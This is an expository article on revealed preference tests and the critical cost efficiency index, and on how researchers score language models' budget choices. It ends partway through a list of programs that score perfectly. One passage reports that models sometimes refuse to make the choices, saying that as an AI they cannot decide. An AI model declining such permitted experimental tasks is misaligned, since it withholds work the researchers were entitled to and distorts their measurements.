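# What Revealed Preference Efficiency Scores Show About the Coherence of AI Systems

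## Budget choices, revealed preference and the efficiency score

Revealed preference analysis is a set of methods in economics for testing whether one stable ranking of the options could have produced all of a chooser's decisions. The researcher needs only a record of what the chooser took and at what prices. The approach goes back to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. Economists have applied such tests to supermarket records, laboratory volunteers, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Since 2023 they have also applied them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

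Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at varying prices. They condensed the 25 answers into an efficiency score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the answers are perfectly consistent with one another. When the goods were two risky assets, the model averaged 0.998 over 100 runs of the exercise, while human subjects averaged 0.980 on the same tasks.

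The model is long out of date, but the score is still in use. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports it for four models, including Llama and Qwen, and the economist Isaiah Andrews has proposed building it into the training of AI systems (Andrews 2026, in *Revealed Rationality*). We need to know how the score is calculated to judge what conclusions it can support.

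### Budget tasks and contradictions

In a budget task, the chooser divides a fixed budget between goods at stated prices. A bundle x lists the quantity of each good, and at prices p it costs p·x, the sum of each good's price times its quantity. A dataset is the set of answers that a researcher scores together, as if one chooser had given them all. In the GPT experiment, each dataset held 25 answers.

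Suppose the chooser takes bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more. Economists call x directly revealed preferred to y, because the chooser could have had y instead. If y would have cost strictly less, the chooser could have bought y plus a little more of everything, so a chooser who always wants more must rank x strictly above y.

*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022) gives an example with two goods and two choices. At prices (0.5, 1), the chooser buys x₁ = (0.4, 0.8), that is, 0.4 units of the first good and 0.8 of the second. At prices (1, 0.5), the chooser buys x₂ = (1, 0). Each bundle costs exactly 1 when it is chosen. At the first prices x₂ would have cost 0.5, and at the second prices x₁ would have cost 0.8.

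| Prices | Cost of x₁ | Cost of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1 (chosen) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 1 (chosen) |

On the first occasion the chooser took x₁ although x₂ cost half as much, which ranks x₁ strictly above x₂. On the second the chooser took x₂ although x₁ was cheaper, which ranks x₂ strictly above x₁. No single ranking is consistent with both choices. The choices look odd even without the arithmetic, because the chooser bought mostly the second good when it was the more expensive one, then bought only the first good after that good's price doubled.

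Contradictions can also run through intermediate bundles. If the chooser's decisions put x directly above y and y directly above z, then x counts as revealed preferred to z, even if z was beyond the budget when the chooser took x. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through a case with three goods. A consumer buys bundle a = (1, 1, 2) for 11 when bundle b = (1, 2, 1) costs 8, and later buys b for 9 when bundle c = (1, 1, 3) costs 8. At the prices of the first purchase c would have cost 15, so no direct comparison puts a above c. The chain through b does. Then the consumer buys c for 15 when a costs 12, and the circle closes. It is an awkward circle, since c contains everything in a plus one more unit of the third good. (The same three purchases also contain two head-on contradictions, between a and b and between b and c.)

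The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out both kinds of contradiction. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, the chooser must never take y when x costs strictly less. The word "strictly" allows for indifference, since someone who finds two bundles equally good may take either one when both cost the same.

Checking chains of choices adds little in the GPT experiment because it uses only two goods. Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 result about two close relatives of GARP, one that checks only pairs of choices and one that also checks chains. With two goods, these tests are equivalent.

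### Afriat's theorem

One might expect that a dataset could pass GARP and still fail some subtler test of rational choice. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for one standard of rationality, it cannot. The standard is the maximization of a utility function, a rule that assigns every bundle a number, higher for better bundles. Such a function rationalizes a dataset if, on every occasion, no affordable bundle has a higher number than the one the chooser took. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes it. (Concave means, roughly, that a blend of two bundles is worth at least the average of the two.)

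One direction is easy. If a utility function rationalizes the choices, then following a chain of revealed preferences can never lead to a lower-ranked bundle and back up to the start, because the utility of the starting bundle would have to exceed itself. The other direction starts from the bare data and builds the function. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the argument, GARP guarantees that one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each choice t such that, for every pair of choices s and t,

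uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ chosen on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all occasions t.

A small change to Echenique's example lets the construction run. Keep the first choice, and let the chooser take (0.4, 1.2) on the second occasion, which again costs 1. At the first occasion's prices that bundle would have cost 1.4, out of reach, so the contradiction is gone. Set u₁ to 0 and both λs to 1. The inequalities then ask only that u₂ lie somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and every value in that range yields a utility function that explains both choices perfectly:

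U(q₁, q₂) = the smaller of 0.5q₁ + q₂ − 1 and u₂ + q₁ + 0.5q₂ − 1.

These functions give different rankings of bundles that the chooser never faced. With u₂ = 0.2, the bundles (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.2) have utilities of −0.1 and −0.2, so the first is better. With u₂ = 0.4, the utilities are −0.1 and 0, so the second is better. The data give no reason to prefer either function. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes in its account of the theorem that if the choices do not reveal bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B, some preference that fits all the data ranks B strictly higher. More choices narrow the range of functions that fit, but a finite dataset does not narrow it to one.

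The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, so the chooser behaved *as if* maximizing it. It does not show how the choices came about, or whether anything inside the chooser represents such a function or computes with it. Chen and colleagues use the same "as if" wording when they conclude that language models can act as if they were rational decision makers.

Choices can fail the test because the theorem requires utility to increase with quantity. Without some requirement of this kind, every dataset would pass, since a function that gives all bundles the same number rationalizes any choices. Requiring continuity and concavity does not make the test stricter, because if any function that always rises with a little more of something rationalizes the data, a continuous and concave one does too. Andrews points out that, because the theorem is an "if and only if" result, a model whose answers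 satisfy GARP has passed everything that this standard of rationality implies for those answers, so no further analysis of the same data could show that it violates the standard.

### From pass or fail to a score

GARP is a yes-or-no test, and datasets often fail it narrowly. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure of how narrowly, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which is the efficiency score in the GPT experiment. It works by demanding stronger evidence before crediting the chooser with a preference. Pick a number e between 0 and 1. At level e, xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if

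e·(pₜ·xₜ) ≥ pₜ·xₛ,

and strictly so if the left side is larger. At e = 0.9, for instance, the analyst infers a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most 90 percent of what the chooser spent. The budgets shrink for the purpose of comparison, while the choices stay as they were. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation of GARP remains.

In Echenique's original example, spending is 1 on both occasions, so the test at level e is whether e is at least as large as the cross-costs of 0.5 and 0.8. At e = 0.9 it exceeds both, and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.79 it is below 0.8, so the comparison that put x₂ above x₁ drops out. The remaining comparison puts x₁ above x₂, which is consistent with a single ranking. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

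The contradiction remains at exactly 0.8. At that level x₂ is weakly above x₁, because both sides of the comparison equal 0.8, and x₁ is strictly above x₂. The contradiction disappears at every level below 0.8. There is therefore no largest passing level, so the careful definition of the score is the supremum of the passing levels, the boundary they approach.

A cycle breaks as soon as one of its comparisons drops out, and the first to drop out is the one in which the rejected bundle cost the largest share of the money spent. In the example that share is 0.8, so the score would still be 0.8 if the other share were 0.1 instead of 0.5. If a dataset contains several cycles, all of them have to break, so the last one to break sets the score. In Kader's three purchases, that is the cycle between a and b, where the rejected bundles cost 8/11 and 7/9 of the spending. The CCEI of the dataset is therefore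 7/9, or about 0.78, although the other two cycles break just below 0.89.

The score is easy to compute. Lowering e can only remove comparisons, so a dataset that passes at one level passes at all lower ones, and a program can find the boundary between passing and failing by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. For 25 choices, each step checks 600 ordered pairs of bundles and follows the chains among them. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give this ease of calculation as the main reason the CCEI is the most common index in empirical work.

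If a dataset scores 0.95, there is a well-behaved utility function under which each chosen bundle is at least as good as any bundle more than 5 percent cheaper. For a score of 0.998, the margin is 0.2 percent. Many empirical papers interpret the shortfall from 1 as money the chooser wasted, but Echenique disputes this. The 0.998 is an average over 100 datasets for risky assets. Of these, 95 had no violation and scored 1, so the other five averaged roughly 0.96.

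A score of 1 is almost equivalent to satisfying GARP. When one comparison in a cycle holds with exact equality, shrinking the budgets even slightly breaks the cycle, so the score is 1 despite the violation. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws each price vector independently from a continuous distribution, the chooser always spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income of its own task.

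Several other indices measure departures from GARP in other units. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe the three that most often appear beside the CCEI:

- The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that satisfy GARP among themselves, which is one half in Echenique's example.
- The money pump index is the money that a trader could extract by exploiting a violation, as a share of the spending involved.
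- The minimum cost index is the cheapest way to delete comparisons until no cycle is left, as a share of total spending. In Echenique's example it is 0.2 out of 2, or 0.1.

Higher scores on the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index mean more consistent choices. A consistent chooser scores zero on the money pump and minimum cost indices.

### Consistency, exploitability and goals

Researchers link such results to the claims that an AI system makes consistent choices, that others cannot exploit it, and that it pursues goals.

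The efficiency score measures consistency, and Afriat's theorem fully supports that inference, but only for the choices in the dataset. A score near 1 means that these answers to these budgets come close to fitting one utility function. Applying that conclusion to other choices by the same system requires further evidence, and the evidence from people is discouraging. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues computed two scores for each of 1,055 shoppers, one from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and one from an experiment with 22 investment decisions. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, scores from tasks about risk, sharing and food correlated moderately with one another, so consistency carried over somewhat between experimental tasks but not from the laboratory to the shop.

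One concern about inconsistent choices is that others can exploit them. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that together leave it with less money and nothing gained. A Dutch book is the equivalent in bets, a combination that loses money whatever happens. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, gives as one reason for studying the subject that a lack of stable preferences could expose AI systems to Dutch books and related security risks. Andrews likewise cites work showing that adversaries can directly exploit incoherent probabilities and preferences in language models. Even if inconsistency makes a system vulnerable, it does not follow that a system with a high score is safe from such schemes. It might answer 25 budget questions consistently and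 still accept a series of losing offers presented in another form.

The claim about goals goes furthest beyond the data. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, open by asking whether language models "behave as if they coherently pursue goals at all". They ask models for the probability that a patient has a disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. From the answers they estimate how heavily each model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, and count how often its decisions match what those weights and probabilities imply. The models were substantially but imperfectly consistent, and all of them struggled to describe the weights that best explained their decisions. This method does not use the CCEI, and it tests coherence in a wider sense than GARP because it compares choices with beliefs as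 well as with one another.

Choices that fit a utility function well do not establish that a system has goals either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven recent models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. Utility rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94 percent accuracy on average, and the paper takes this to show that each model has a single coherent ranking. But the paper is about what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap", and a disposition to rank an outcome highly when asked is different from a disposition to bring it about. Budget tasks like those given to GPT require only allocations, so they give a model no chance to pursue an outcome by changing circumstances. Even when a system does pursue something, the consistency of its choices does not determine what it pursues. Andrews stresses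 that a model could satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and utility function were both terrible.

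## How a language model's budget choices are collected and scored

A language model has no purchase records, so researchers have to prompt it to make choices before they can score them. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and later researchers reused their tasks. Even with the same tasks, how researchers prompt the model and group its answers determines what the efficiency score measures.

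### From prompt to score

Chen and colleagues queried the model through OpenAI's programming interface, which let them fix its settings and automate thousands of requests. In a system message, they told the model to act as "a human decision maker" over 25 rounds of decisions, to give "solutions that you like most" and to answer in every round. They then described the task in an assistant message, a type that normally contains the model's own replies. In the risk version, the decision maker divides 100 points between Asset A and Asset B and receives the return from only one of them, each with a 50 percent chance.

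The 25 decisions followed as user messages, each stating that a point invested in A returns M dollars and a point invested in B returns N dollars. The researchers drew M and N at random between 0.1 and 1, to two decimal places, with at least one of them 0.5 or higher.

Each return is the inverse of a price. If a point in A returns 0.8 dollars, a dollar from A costs 1.25 points, and if a point in B returns 0.2 dollars, a dollar from B costs 5 points. A model that answers "80 and 20" has bought the bundle (64, 4), which costs 64 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 100 points.

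Suppose the returns are swapped in a later round and the model again puts 80 points on the better-paying asset. It now holds (4, 64) instead of (64, 4). Each bundle would have cost 325 points in the round when the model chose the other, which is more than its budget, so neither choice reveals a preference between them. A model that put only 10 points on the better-paying asset each time would hold (8, 18) and then (18, 8). Each of these bundles would have cost 62.5 points in the round when the model chose the other, so the two choices contradict each other and the CCEI is 0.625.

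The other three domains kept the arithmetic and changed the goods:

- In the time task, the model divided points between dollars today and a check that it could cash in one month.
- In the social task, it divided them between itself and an anonymous stranger.
- In the food task, it bought kilograms of meat and tomatoes.

Chen and colleagues ran each domain 100 times with the model's temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word or word fragment. The runs produced 400 datasets of 25 decisions each, or 10,000 decisions in total. To check that the model understood the instructions, they also asked it three test questions in each domain, 25 times each, and it made no mistakes.

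In July 2023, the researchers gave the same tasks to 347 people, a representative US sample from the online platform Prolific. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the experiment, and the sample sizes in their regressions imply that 115 people received the baseline version. Each person made 100 decisions, 25 per domain. The median participant finished in about half an hour, or about 18 seconds per decision including the instructions.

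### The baseline results

The model had the higher average score in every domain.

| Domain | Mean CCEI, GPT | Mean CCEI, people | GPT runs without violations | People without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

The last column is derived from a measure in the paper's appendix that subtracts the pass rate of random choosers from that of the subjects. The gaps in mean CCEI are statistically significant but small, at most 0.036. The pass rates differ much more, because even the smallest inconsistency fails GARP. The 19 social runs that failed must have averaged about 0.98. The human scores were also good by the standards of the field. Averages in the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918.

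High scores could come from answers that cluster in one place whatever the prices. To check for this, Chen and colleagues computed, for each dataset, the rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative quantity bought. A value of −1 means that the model always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price was higher. The average correlations for the model and for people were −0.984 and −0.826 for risk, −0.966 and −0.788 for time, −0.951 and −0.681 for social preferences, and −0.992 and −0.673 for food.

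The correlation between relative quantity and relative price can be −1 even if the model ignores prices. A model that puts 50 points on each good in every round gets fewer units of the more expensive good, so the relative quantity moves exactly opposite to the relative price. Any other fixed split of the points also gives a correlation of −1. The preference estimates are needed to tell whether the model moved its points in response to prices.

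### A rule that fits all four domains

Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters to the choices, leaving out datasets that scored below 0.95. The weight α measures how much the first good counts relative to the second. In the risk task, it is the weight on the better of the two outcomes. The parameter ρ measures how readily the chooser substitutes one good for the other. With equal weights, a chooser with ρ = 1 spends everything on the cheaper good, one with ρ = 0 splits the points evenly whatever the prices, and one with a very negative ρ buys nearly equal quantities of both.

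| Domain | α, GPT | α, people | ρ, GPT | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The values of ρ near 0.5 show that the model moved points toward the cheaper good. Chen and colleagues interpret the estimates from the different domains as showing that GPT is closer than people to maximizing expected utility, more patient, more concerned for others and less fond of meat.

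The model's columns also invite a simpler explanation, because both parameters are close to one half everywhere. The fitted function implies that the share of points spent on the first good is

g / ((p₁/p₂)ʳ + g), where r = ρ/(1 − ρ) and g = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ)).

If α and ρ are both exactly one half, then r and g both equal 1 and the share becomes p₂/(p₁ + p₂). This equals M/(M + N) in terms of the returns in the prompt, so the chooser divides the points in proportion to those returns. Returns of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to 80 and 20 points. The four fitted functions come close, assigning between 78 and 83 points to the good with the higher return.

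The appendix contains sample answers to a test question with these same returns, in which the model was asked to explain itself. The model gave 80 points to itself and 20 to the stranger, which is the proportional split. But it put 75 points on today and 25 on next month, and 70 on meat and 30 on tomatoes, so it did not follow the rule exactly.

A chooser who follows the proportional rule scores a perfect 1, since the rule maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. By Afriat's theorem, a perfect score means only that the choices look as if they maximize a utility function. The model may have weighed its own income against a stranger's and meat against tomatoes, and arrived at nearly the same trade-off each time, or it may have applied the same arithmetic in all four scenarios. Either way, the efficiency score is the same. The near-identical estimates favor the second explanation,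 and so does the fall in scores when Chen and colleagues displayed the same prices in inverted form.

### What counts as one chooser

Revealed preference theory was built for a single agent facing explicit budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that tests of language models replace both, treating the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. The budget is hardly a problem in the GPT experiment, since the prompt states 100 points and two rates of return. It is less clear that the model counts as a single agent. A person's 25 choices belong together because one person made them, but a researcher testing a model has to decide which answers to pool.

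Chen and colleagues treated each run of 25 answers in one domain as a separate chooser. Pooling all 2,500 answers in a domain would be a harder test, because extra choices can add contradictions but never remove any. The pooled score therefore could not be higher than the lowest score from a single run.

Their appendix reports something close to a pooled test, which they ran to check that their budgets could detect violations. They built 10,000 artificial subjects, each with 25 choices drawn at random from those the real subjects had made. When the choices came from different people, at least 95 percent of the artificial subjects violated GARP in every domain. When they came from different GPT runs, the violation rates were 7.9 percent for risk, 26.3 percent for time, 26.0 percent for social and 8.5 percent for food, compared with 5, 11, 19 and 8 percent within single runs. For risk and food,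 answers from different runs were almost as consistent with each other as answers from the same run, which is good evidence that all the runs followed one pattern of choice. For time, mixing the runs more than doubled the violation rate.

Which choices should be scored together as one chooser's also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, because it is not clear that a model acting as two different people should have the same preferences. But if a model answers two descriptions of the same budget differently, he counts the resulting contradictions against it. He therefore treats the chooser as the model in a given role, however the questions are worded. The 2023 baseline defines the chooser more narrowly, as GPT-3.5-Turbo acting as "a human decision maker" and answering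 questions in one fixed wording.

### Earlier answers in the model's context

A language model generates text piece by piece, and everything already in its context can influence what comes next. If the context includes its earlier answers, the model can stay consistent by continuing the pattern in those answers.

Chen and colleagues write that they sent the 25 questions "continuously, without interruption" to make the results more replicable and reduce the variance of the answers. This wording leaves the format somewhat unclear. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, which shares two researchers with the 2023 study, classifies the format as single-turn, meaning that one prompt contains all the questions and the model answers them in one reply. In that format, the model has all 25 price pairs before it writes its first answer, and its earlier answers are in the context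 when it writes the later ones.

The 2025 study reran the risk and social tasks on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 runs per model and domain. Its baseline was multi-turn. The researchers asked one question at a time and kept the previous questions and answers in the conversation, so that the model could draw on its own past choices but not on future prices. They chose this format because it is closer to how people go through an experiment. They also:

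- left the temperature at each model's default, between 0.3 and 1;
- included a worked example and questions to test understanding;
- required answers in a fixed machine-readable format.

Average scores ranged from 0.953 to 1.000. When the researchers put all 25 questions into one prompt instead, the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed, but the smaller models' scores dropped. Qwen's score for risk, for example, fell from 0.980 to 0.739.

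That comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier answers, because the model can see them in both formats. Neither study ran the cleaner test of presenting each budget in a fresh conversation and then scoring the 25 answers together. The artificial subjects from the 2023 experiment are a partial substitute. If the model had chosen an arbitrary rule at the start of each run and then copied itself, answers from different runs would have been inconsistent with each other, as answers from different people were, but they were mostly consistent. Copying therefore cannot explain most of the agreement between runs, although seeing the other 24 questions may still have helped the model arrive at the same rule each time.

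Earlier answers in the context also affect what a score of exactly 1 means. Andrews's proof that ties have probability zero requires each choice to depend only on its own round, which may not hold when the model has other rounds in its context.

### Why runs differ at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable continuation, so Chen and colleagues describe its answers as deterministic. Yet some of their runs violated GARP and others did not, mainly, it must be, because prices differed between runs. The researchers compared each run with random choices on the same budgets it faced, which implies that the budgets were not the same for every run.

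Hardware can add a little noise. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* explains that small numerical differences between processors can change a model's output even when it always takes the most probable option. Fixing the random seed reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

The 100 runs are one model's answers to 100 price lists, whereas the 115 human datasets come from 115 people. This difference affects how to interpret one of the study's main findings, that GPT's preferences vary less than those of human subjects. The standard deviation of α was between 0.005 and 0.024 across runs, compared with 0.103 to 0.236 across people. For ρ, it was between 0.024 and 0.072 across runs, compared with 0.295 to 4.384 across people. A narrow spread is expected from a single system given the same instructions each time. It is evidence that the model's behavior was stable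 across price lists, and the natural comparison would be one person repeating the experiment 100 times. Similarly, the significance tests support the claim that this model, with these prompts, scored higher than the average person, but not a claim about language models in general, because the sample contains only one.

### Refusals and stakes

Language models sometimes reply that, as an AI, they cannot make decisions. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by demanding an answer in every round and warning that they would treat a missing answer as a random choice. However, they left refusals out of the analysis. This tends to make the model look more consistent than the announced rule would, since random choices tend to create contradictions. The resulting score covers only the rounds in which the model made a choice. How much that matters depends on how often the model refuses, and at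 the highest temperature they tried, almost a tenth of the responses were invalid.

The 2025 researchers discarded refusals, badly formatted replies and allocations that did not add up to 100 points, and kept asking until they had 25 valid answers. Replacing answers could make a model that often fails look better than it is, but it can hardly have affected their baseline averages, because only Llama gave any invalid answers, in a single run of the risk task.

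The models had no stake in their choices, and the human subjects had only a small one. Each person received $6 for taking part, and one in 30 received a bonus based on one randomly chosen decision. The food task was hypothetical even for the people, and the bonus was a flat $50 if the chosen decision came from that task. The smallest share of people passed GARP on the food task, so weak incentives may account for part of the model's lead there.

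In the 2025 experiment, the prompt included a pretend payment rule, under which one of the 25 decisions would determine the model's payoff. The system message for the risk task also included an instruction to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", while the one for the social task kept the older phrase about what the model likes most. A model that took the instruction to mean the highest expected payoff could put all its points on the better-paying asset in every round and score 1 without any preferences of its own about risk. But the instruction was not necessary for a high score. When the researchers removed the payment rule and went back to the older phrase, GPT-4o's average risk-task score fell by only 0.004, and they found no substantial effect on the other models.

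Qwen's average score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.802 when the imaginary returns were 1,000 times larger. Multiplying both returns by the same number leaves relative prices unchanged, so a chooser who divides the points in proportion to the returns would give the same answers at either scale.

### The gap at the frontier

The CCEI evidence is out of date. Andrews's account of GARP tests on language models, updated in August 2026, includes no budget experiment on that year's leading systems.

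Recent studies ask related questions about newer models using other tasks. Buchanan and Foster (2026) use choice experiments to test whether models' choices satisfy axioms such as transitivity. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in which models chose between two gambles and, in separate sessions, put a price on each. They often chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, and judgments from separate sessions often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. This shows that current models can contradict themselves when their answers are not all in one context, which neither budget experiment was set up to detect. It does not show that fresh conversations alone would lower a CCEI, because the question changed along with the session.

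## How much a perfect score rules out

A score of 1 is evidence of utility maximization only if choosers who don't maximize utility would have scored lower on the same budgets. Economists faced this problem with household data long before they tested language models. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that when a household's purchases pass a revealed preference test, it is hard to know whether to credit the theory or to conclude that almost any purchases would have passed.

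A utility maximizer always satisfies GARP. If another kind of chooser satisfies it with probability q, a pass multiplies by 1/q the odds that the subject is a maximizer rather than that kind of chooser. On the budgets of the GPT experiment, q is 0.001 for random choosers, so a pass is strong evidence against random choice. Several trivial computer programs have a q of 1 on the same budgets, so a pass provides no evidence that the subject is a maximizer rather than one of those programs.

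### Random choosers as a benchmark

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual benchmark to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines, and to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 examined how often revealed preference tests would detect such consumers. In Bronars's test, a program takes each real budget and draws one allocation that spends all the money, with every such allocation equally likely. In the GPT experiment, it would put any number of points between 0 and 100 on the first good. After 25 draws, the program checks for violations of GARP, and it repeats this for many simulated consumers. The share who violate GARP is the power of the test against random choice.

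Chen and colleagues found that 99.9 percent of their simulated random choosers violated GARP, so a run of 25 GPT answers without a violation is very unlikely to come from random choice.

Power says how hard a test is, and the pass rate says how many subjects got through it. A measure called predictive success combines the two:

predictive success = hit rate − area.

Predictive success is the hit rate minus the area. The hit rate is the share of subjects who pass, and the area is the share of all possible choices that would pass. Revealed preference studies usually calculate the area as one minus Bronars's power. Demuynck (2015) explains in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* that the measure lies between −1 and 1, and that zero means subjects pass no more often than random choosers. If 90 of 100 subjects pass, predictive success is 0.05 when 85 percent of random choosers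 pass on the same budgets, and 0.80 when 10 percent do.

Demuynck calculated GARP's predictive success for 671 Spanish households, using eight quarters of spending on 14 categories of goods. It was 0.012, with a confidence interval that included zero. The published figures imply that about 92 percent of the households passed, but so would about 91 percent of random choosers. In the GPT experiment, only 0.1 percent of random choosers would pass, so predictive success almost equals the pass rate. Predictive success was 0.809 even in the social task, where the fewest GPT runs passed.

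The same subtraction works for the efficiency score. Chen and colleagues call the result the Selten score, after the economist Reinhard Selten:

Selten score = CCEI − average CCEI of random choosers on the same budgets.

GPT's average CCEI exceeded that of random choosers by 0.274 to 0.281, depending on the domain, and people's exceeded it by 0.244 to 0.266. Subtracting these differences from the average CCEIs shows that random choosers scored about 0.72, so a CCEI of 0.86 on these budgets is only halfway between random choice and perfect consistency.

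### Why some budgets test harder than others

An example with two rounds shows where the test's power comes from. Two goods return 0.8 and 0.6 per point in the first round, and the returns are swapped in the second. The choices contradict each other only if the chooser puts less than 3/7 of the points (about 43 of 100) on the better-paying good in both rounds. A random chooser does this with probability 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, or 18 percent, and so passes with probability 40/49. The two-good example that opens *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) has the same proportions.

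With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold falls to 20 points and the chance of a contradiction to 4 percent. If the returns are 0.8 and 0.6 in one round and 0.4 and 0.3 in the next, no contradiction is possible, because two choices can conflict only if their budget lines cross. Here, every option in the second round was also available in the first, but no option that uses up the first budget is available in the second.

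In the swapped example, the chance of a conflict rises toward one quarter as the two returns approach each other. But similar prices also make the conflicts mild. With returns of 0.80 and 0.79, even the worst pair of choices has a CCEI of about 0.99. In a design of nearly identical budgets, many random choosers would therefore fail the pass-or-fail test but still get high efficiency scores.

Chen and colleagues took their price rule from a 2014 experiment on people by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues. The rule requires at least one return of 0.5 or more, which excludes small budgets that would lie inside most of the others and add little to the test.

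The number of budgets matters because a single contradiction is enough to fail. Twenty-five choices form 300 pairs, so even if each pair has only a modest chance of a contradiction, a random chooser will almost certainly fail. With two goods, checking these pairs is enough to detect any contradiction.

Andrews accepts that the GPT experiment had enough power for its purpose, but points out that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He suggests that GARP may be a more demanding test for language models in richer settings, since researchers can collect far more choices from a model than from a person. Adding budgets does make the test harder, but adding goods without adding budgets usually makes it easier for a random chooser to pass.

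When Crawford and Tian add a third good to their two-budget example, the share of possible choices that pass rises from 82 to about 95 percent. They prove that for a fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods K grows:

share passing ≥ 1 − C·exp(−cK).

Here C depends on the number of budgets and c on the prices. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that prices keep varying across goods. It applies to large K, so adding a good may not raise the share in some small examples.

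In every cycle, at least one bundle bought in one round was also affordable in another round where average prices were higher relative to the budget. This can happen only if the bundle is concentrated on goods that were cheap in the more expensive round. A random chooser often buys such a bundle when there are two goods. With 20 goods, random spending usually spreads over all of them, so the bundle's cost stays close to what average prices would imply. The bundle is then usually unaffordable in the more expensive round, which makes a cycle less likely.

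Crawford and Tian simulated the 2014 design with 25 budgets and 20 goods, and 60 percent of random choosers passed, compared with about 0.1 percent in the two-good GPT experiment. When they drew prices with the spread found in American grocery data, 99 percent passed. Adding budgets only slows the test's loss of power as goods are added. With the grocery-like prices, the passing share exceeds 95 percent at 11 goods if there are 10 budgets, and reaches that level at 20 goods if there are 50.

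A tester can recover some power by demanding more than GARP. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, nearly every random chooser passes GARP. If the tester also requires consistent choices within six groups of four goods each, at most 7 percent pass. However, this tests the stronger hypothesis that the chooser's preferences among the goods in one group don't depend on the amounts of goods in the others, and a chooser could fail it while maximizing an ordinary utility function.

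None of this refutes Andrews. A language model might make more mistakes with 20 goods than with two, and then it would fail the richer test more often. But a perfect score on 25 budgets with 20 goods would be much weaker evidence against random choice than a perfect score on 25 budgets with two goods.

### Four programs that score exactly 1

Random choosers are only one alternative to utility maximization. A program that follows a fixed rule can pass GARP on any number of budgets. One way to prove that it does is to find a utility function that its choices maximize on every budget. By Afriat's theorem, those choices satisfy GARP, so the CCEI is 1.

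Let the goods cost p_A and p_B points per unit, let x_A and x_B be the quantities bought, and let the budget be 100 points. Each of these four programs scores exactly 1:

- One program spends half on each good. If a chooser spends s points on A, the product of the two quantities is s(100 − s)/(p_A·p_B). Whatever the prices, this is largest at s = 50. The program therefore mimics a maximizer of x_A·x_B.
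- Another buys only the cheaper good. A point buys 1/p_A units of A or 1/p_B units of B, so the total number of units is largest when every point goes to the cheaper good. This mimics a maximizer of x_A + x_B. If the prices are equal, every split gives the same total, so any way of breaking the tie will do.
- A third always buys good A. No affordable bundle contains more of A than the 100/p_A units it gets, so it mimics a maximizer of x_A, a chooser who does not care about B.
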